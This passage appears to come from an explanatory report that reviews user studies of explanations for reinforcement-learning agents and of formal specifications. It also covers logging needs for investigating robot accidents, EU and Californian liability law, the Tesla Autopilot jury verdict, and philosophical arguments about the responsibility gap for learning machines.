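*Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2023) uses probabilistic model checking to answer questions about teams of robots. A user can ask, for example, why the robots don't clear an obstacle before they fight a fire. The program builds a small MDP from recorded runs and checks whether any run could follow the requested order. If it finds none, it runs the policies further from the most promising states. If it still finds none, it lists every reason the plan fails.

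In one study, 88 people read why one plan would fail and then judged whether a new plan would work. On average, they got 3.1 answers out of 4 right with the full list of reasons, and 0.6 with an adapted earlier method. The possible answers were "yes", "no" and "not sure", so people choosing at random would have got about 1.3 right. The earlier method gave only the first reason for failure, so people who saw a plan that fixed it could reasonably think the plan would work. If an inquiry reported only the robot's fault at far, readers would similarly assume that correcting it made the robot safe, but the crash probability would still be 0.11.

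### Liking an explanation and understanding the agent

Many studies ask people how satisfying or clear they found an explanation. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) compared such ratings with results on a test that had right answers. Towers, Du and colleagues trained Ms. Pac-Man agents with four different rewards: for eating dots, for eating energy pills and ghosts, for staying alive, and for losing a life quickly. They showed 100 people explanations of an agent's decisions and asked which of the four goals the agent was pursuing, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

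| Explanation | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| video of the agent in a similar past situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| summary of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| description of the next action in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People rated the description of the next action almost as highly as the video, although it barely helped them. Those who were "very confident" in answers based on it were right only 21 per cent of the time. With the saliency map, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that people and the network gave weight to different parts of the screen for the same goal. Most of the reward summary's success came from a single goal, because only the agent that tried to lose a life expected negative rewards.

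The study had weaknesses. Each person answered only four questions per explanation, the survey had no attention checks, and some participants said the instructions confused them. An engineer might also get more from a saliency map than members of the public did.

Towers's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents’ Decision-Making*, includes a survey of the same design and an earlier one that collected ratings. Its abstract concludes that people preferred explanations of the agent's future in both surveys. That conclusion fits the video better than the reward summary, which was rated lowest of the four in the published study.

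Other experiments have found the same gap between ratings and performance. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), which did not involve reinforcement learning, people learning about Social Security reported satisfaction with placebic explanations, which look like explanations but give the reader nothing to use. Only a test of what they had learned showed that actionable explanations worked better. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), people gave feedback to an agent and then judged whether its new policy was an improvement. They were similarly satisfied with all the explanations, but one kind led to better judgements.

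In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers should measure what an explanation enables people to do. People's ratings of an explanation depend on who they are and how researchers word the questions, and people can like an explanation that doesn't serve its purpose. Gyevnar and Towers propose testing, for example, whether people can predict the agent's next action, identify its goal, or find a change in the situation that would make it act differently. They also recommend a comparison group that gets no explanation, which Madumal and colleagues included and Boggess and colleagues did not. Gyevnar and Towers would still collect ratings, because someone who is confident and wrong may be worse off than someone who has seen no explanation.

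The test about changing the situation is the most useful one for an accident inquiry. After reading the report, a judge could say whether the robot would brake for a nearby worker if it were already moving slowly. Someone who had learned only that "the robot brakes when a worker is near" would wrongly answer yes.

Inquiries also have to explain uncertainty. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) tested explanations that separated what must happen from what may happen, such as "task B *may* need to be completed". The 21 participants predicted the robots' behaviour better with these than with explanations that listed only certainties, and took no longer. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who has to tell a court that a probability lies between 0.10 and 0.55, but the participants were university volunteers with an average age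 of 24. None of these studies recruited judges or accident investigators, or asked anyone to decide who was at fault.

### Checking a formal specification

Formal methods seem to have an advantage here because each symbol in a specification has a defined meaning. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether this helps people check a robot's behaviour. The title stands for signal temporal logic, a language for rules such as "within 10 steps, reach the flag, and never come within one square of an opponent". They showed 62 people a map of a capture-the-flag game and a specification, and asked whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win.

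People were right 45 per cent of the time, with three answers to choose from. They tended to accept specifications, including those that allowed the robot to lose, which is the worst way for a safety check to fail. Siu and colleagues think many people stopped once they had found one winning plan. Participants preferred an English translation to a formula or a decision tree, but they were no more accurate with it. Those who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

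Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that claimed formal specifications were interpretable. None had tested the claim on people.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve performance by making people work through examples, in a follow-up also called *STL*. Some of the 55 participants had to draw three winning routes before they could accept a specification, or one losing route before they could reject it. Average accuracy was 65 per cent, but this time there were only two possible answers. People who drew routes did not do significantly better than the others.

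These results mean that a judge should not have to decide from a formula whether the inquiry checked the right property, though they do not weaken a model checker's calculation. It would be safer for the analyst to look for a run that satisfies the formula but still hurts somebody, and show it to the judge. If the property were "the robot brakes whenever it is moving fast near a worker", the analyst could show the recorded crash, which satisfies that property.

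### The records each method needs

An investigator can do none of this without records, and most of them have to exist before the accident.

| Question | Method | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs guaranteed the action? | abductive explanation | the exact input, the network's weights |
| How risky was each action? | risk trees | the state, the environment model and the trials behind it, the risk limit |
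| Would the crash have happened anyway? | counterfactual bounds | the whole trace, the model's intervals, any footage |
| How much did each party contribute? | Shapley value | observations, actions and software versions of every agent |
| Was harm the aim? | intention quotient, soid | the model for the first, the program's code for the second |

The log should contain the numbers that reached the network, because the network may choose a different action if the camera image is later compressed or cropped. The log should also record the robot's commands separately from what its motors did, because a failure to brake and a decision not to brake look the same in a record of speeds.

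The investigator also needs to know which version of the policy was running, because manufacturers update software and the network on the robot a month after the crash may not be the one that controlled it at the time. Storing a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights with each run would let the investigator check that the manufacturer had handed over the right file. If the policy randomises, the investigator needs the random seed to reproduce its choices. The seed does not reproduce variation in the floor or the worker's behaviour, so the uncertainty about that noise remains. If the network has memory, the log must include its hidden state or start early enough for the investigator to reconstruct it.

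Storage is affordable except for camera images. A robot that records 100 sensor readings ten times a second, at four bytes each, produces about 115 megabytes in an eight-hour shift. A camera that takes a one-megabyte image ten times a second would produce 288 gigabytes. To save space, a manufacturer could keep images only from runs that go wrong, but it should also keep a random sample of ordinary runs. Otherwise, late braking would appear to fail every time, although it works four times out of five.

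The environment model also needs records of who chose its states, how many trials each probability is based on, what floor those trials were run on, and how well the model predicted runs that its builders had not used to build it. Without these records, the other side can challenge the model only by building another.

### European rules on logs and explanations

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, to help identify risky situations and monitor the systems after sale. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. For most systems, the Act doesn't list what a log must contain, so a provider could plausibly comply without storing the network's inputs or the policy version.

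These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, amended the Act to postpone them. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The rules for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. For AI built into regulated products, the trade association Leaseurope gives the date as 2 August 2028.

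The warehouse robot is treated differently because it is machinery. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the amendment moved machinery to a part of the Act under which most of the Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly, to avoid overlap with the EU's Machinery Regulation. The European Commission is to write the technical duties for high-risk AI into the Machinery Regulation later. Until then, according to the French workplace-safety body EUROGIP, manufacturers may rely on standards made for the AI Act, and the Machinery Regulation's own safety requirements still apply in full.

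Those requirements, which take effect on 20 January 2027, come closer in one respect to what an investigator needs. A machine's control system with "self-evolving" behaviour must be able to record data on the decisions of its safety software, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year. But the data serve only to prove compliance to a national authority, so an injured worker gets no right to them. It is also debatable whether a policy that stopped learning before sale counts as self-evolving.

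The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation makes a decision that significantly affects them, based on the output of an AI system. The right covers most of the systems listed in Annex III. People can ask the organisation for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right is in a different chapter from the duties postponed until December 2027, so it is debatable whether it is postponed too. It would be hard to apply to the warehouse collision, because the collision was not a decision the company made about the worker. It would fit better if the company used an AI system to allocate shifts based on workers' past behaviour.

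### Product liability

The revised Product Liability Directive is more useful to the injured worker. Member states had to pass national laws implementing it by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It treats software as a product. Robots sold earlier remain under the 1985 rules. The worker doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent, only that the product was defective, that there was damage, and that the defect caused it.

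A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable form, so the studies described above have some practical importance. A table of the robot's actions in each state might meet this requirement, but a file of network weights is unlikely to.

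The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer does not disclose the evidence it has, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. When a case is so complex that proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely for the court to presume it. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

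A manufacturer may lawfully delete a log before the worker's time to sue runs out. The worker has three years from when he knows, or should know, of the damage, the defect and the responsible company, but the manufacturer may have to keep the log for only six months or a year. Since the disclosure duty covers evidence that the manufacturer still has, deletion might not trigger the first presumption. The worker would then depend on the rule for excessively difficult cases.

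The formal analysis would provide separate evidence on defect and causation. A crash probability of 0.2, where another policy could have achieved 0.02, is strong evidence that the robot was less safe than people were entitled to expect. The evidence on causation depends on how the worker describes the defect. If the defect is the decision at far alone, the chance that the crash would not have happened without it is between 0.45 and 0.90, depending on the causal model, so a court that asks whether causation is more likely than not could decide either way. If the defect is the policy as a whole, compared with one that always brakes, the chance is 0.90 under all three causal models, so a well-advised worker would describe the defect this way.

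Under the Directive, if several companies are liable for the same damage, the worker can claim all of it from any of them, and a third party's contribution does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The Shapley shares of 0.375 for the robot and 0.525 for the supervisor would therefore matter later, when the companies divide the compensation among themselves. The worker's own carelessness, however, can reduce what he receives.

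### The defence that the AI acted by itself

California's AB 316, which has applied since 1 January 2026, covers lawsuits against anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. The defendant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

AB 316 removes only one defence. A manufacturer could not defend itself by saying that the robot had taught itself to keep its speed at far and that nobody had told it to. It can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. For example, it could argue that early braking would have failed on that floor, or that the second robot's operator had blocked the safer aisle. A model of the environment can be used to test both claims. The plaintiff still has to establish a legal ground for liability.

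### A jury that divided the fault

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a stop sign at the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were beside it. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 per cent at fault and Tesla 33 per cent. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

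Tesla argued that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's braking, and that he alone was to blame. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let Autopilot operate on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged drivers to rely on it too much. Tesla had also said it could not find certain crash data, but an expert for the plaintiffs recovered them from the car's computer.

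Autopilot was not a reinforcement learning agent of the kind described here, but a formal analysis could have helped the jury with some of its questions. At about 62 miles per hour (28 metres per second), a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 55 metres to stop. Investigators could compare that distance with how far the car was from the parked vehicle when the software first registered it. They could also replay the approach without the pressure on the accelerator to see whether the system would have braked in time.

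The division of fault is harder to calculate. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attentive driver would have avoided the crash with probability 0.95, that blocking Autopilot from running on that road would have prevented it with probability 0.5, and that both together would have done so with probability 0.97. The Shapley values are then 0.71 for the driver and 0.26 for the company, or 73 and 27 per cent of the total, which is not far from the jury's split. But if blocking Autopilot alone would have prevented the crash with probability 0.8, the split becomes 58 and 42 per cent.

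The difference depends on whether McGee would have reached for his phone if he had been steering himself. A model of the car cannot show this, but studies of how drivers behave with and without such systems might provide some evidence. A jury also considers matters outside this calculation, such as how Tesla advertised the system.

### The responsibility gap

All these laws assume that some person or company can fairly be made to answer for a machine. Andreas Matthias (2004), a philosopher, denied this for machines that learn, in *The Responsibility Gap*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

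1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew enough about what they were doing and had control over it.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets this condition. The manufacturer determines how the machine behaves and describes it in a manual, and an operator who ignores the manual takes over responsibility.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it operates, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do.
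4. Nobody therefore has enough control over the machine's actions to be responsible for them.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close. Robert Sparrow (2007) argued similarly that nobody should use autonomous weapons, because it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander and pointless to punish the machine.

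The third premise is weaker than it looks for an agent like the warehouse robot, because its policy stopped changing when training ended and can be examined. Gross calculated the failure probability of a neural network for bridge maintenance that no one could interpret. A manufacturer that could have done the same for its robot, and found a safer policy, cannot say that the danger was unforeseeable. It could have foreseen the danger without knowing that this robot would hit this worker, just as car makers can foresee brake failures without knowing which brakes will fail.

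The premise holds better for a robot that keeps learning in the warehouse, because a check made before sale reveals little about its policy six months later. A common reply to Matthias is that whoever decided to let it keep learning is responsible, much as a drunk driver is responsible for a crash he was too drunk to prevent. This reply works only if that person could have foreseen the risk when deciding. If the company tested each update and the crash came from something nobody had reason to expect, blaming the company seems unfair. But such a crash resembles the ordinary accidents that non-learning machines also cause.

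The first premise concerns moral responsibility, which the law does not always require. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer pays for a defect whether or not it was at fault, and a court may consider a product's ability to go on learning when deciding whether the product was defective. This reply secures compensation for the worker but does not quite answer Matthias, who asked whether anyone deserves blame. John Danaher (2016) thought that people who suffer harm often want to see a wrongdoer punished, and that strict liability does not provide one. He called this the retribution gap.

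Deborah Johnson (2015) objected to the whole argument, saying that whether a gap opens depends on what people decide about responsibility while they develop and adopt a technology, not on how complex it is. That seems right about much of the warehouse case. Before selling the robot, the manufacturer could have set a limit on acceptable risk, named the person who approved it, and committed to keeping the logs for as long as anyone could sue.

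Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) think the responsibility gap is real but consists of several gaps with different remedies. Besides the lack of a culpable person, they describe cases in which the people involved cannot explain the system's behaviour to those it harmed or to the public. Explicit models can help in these cases, but only if the people who receive the explanation can use it, and the user studies give no reason to assume they can.
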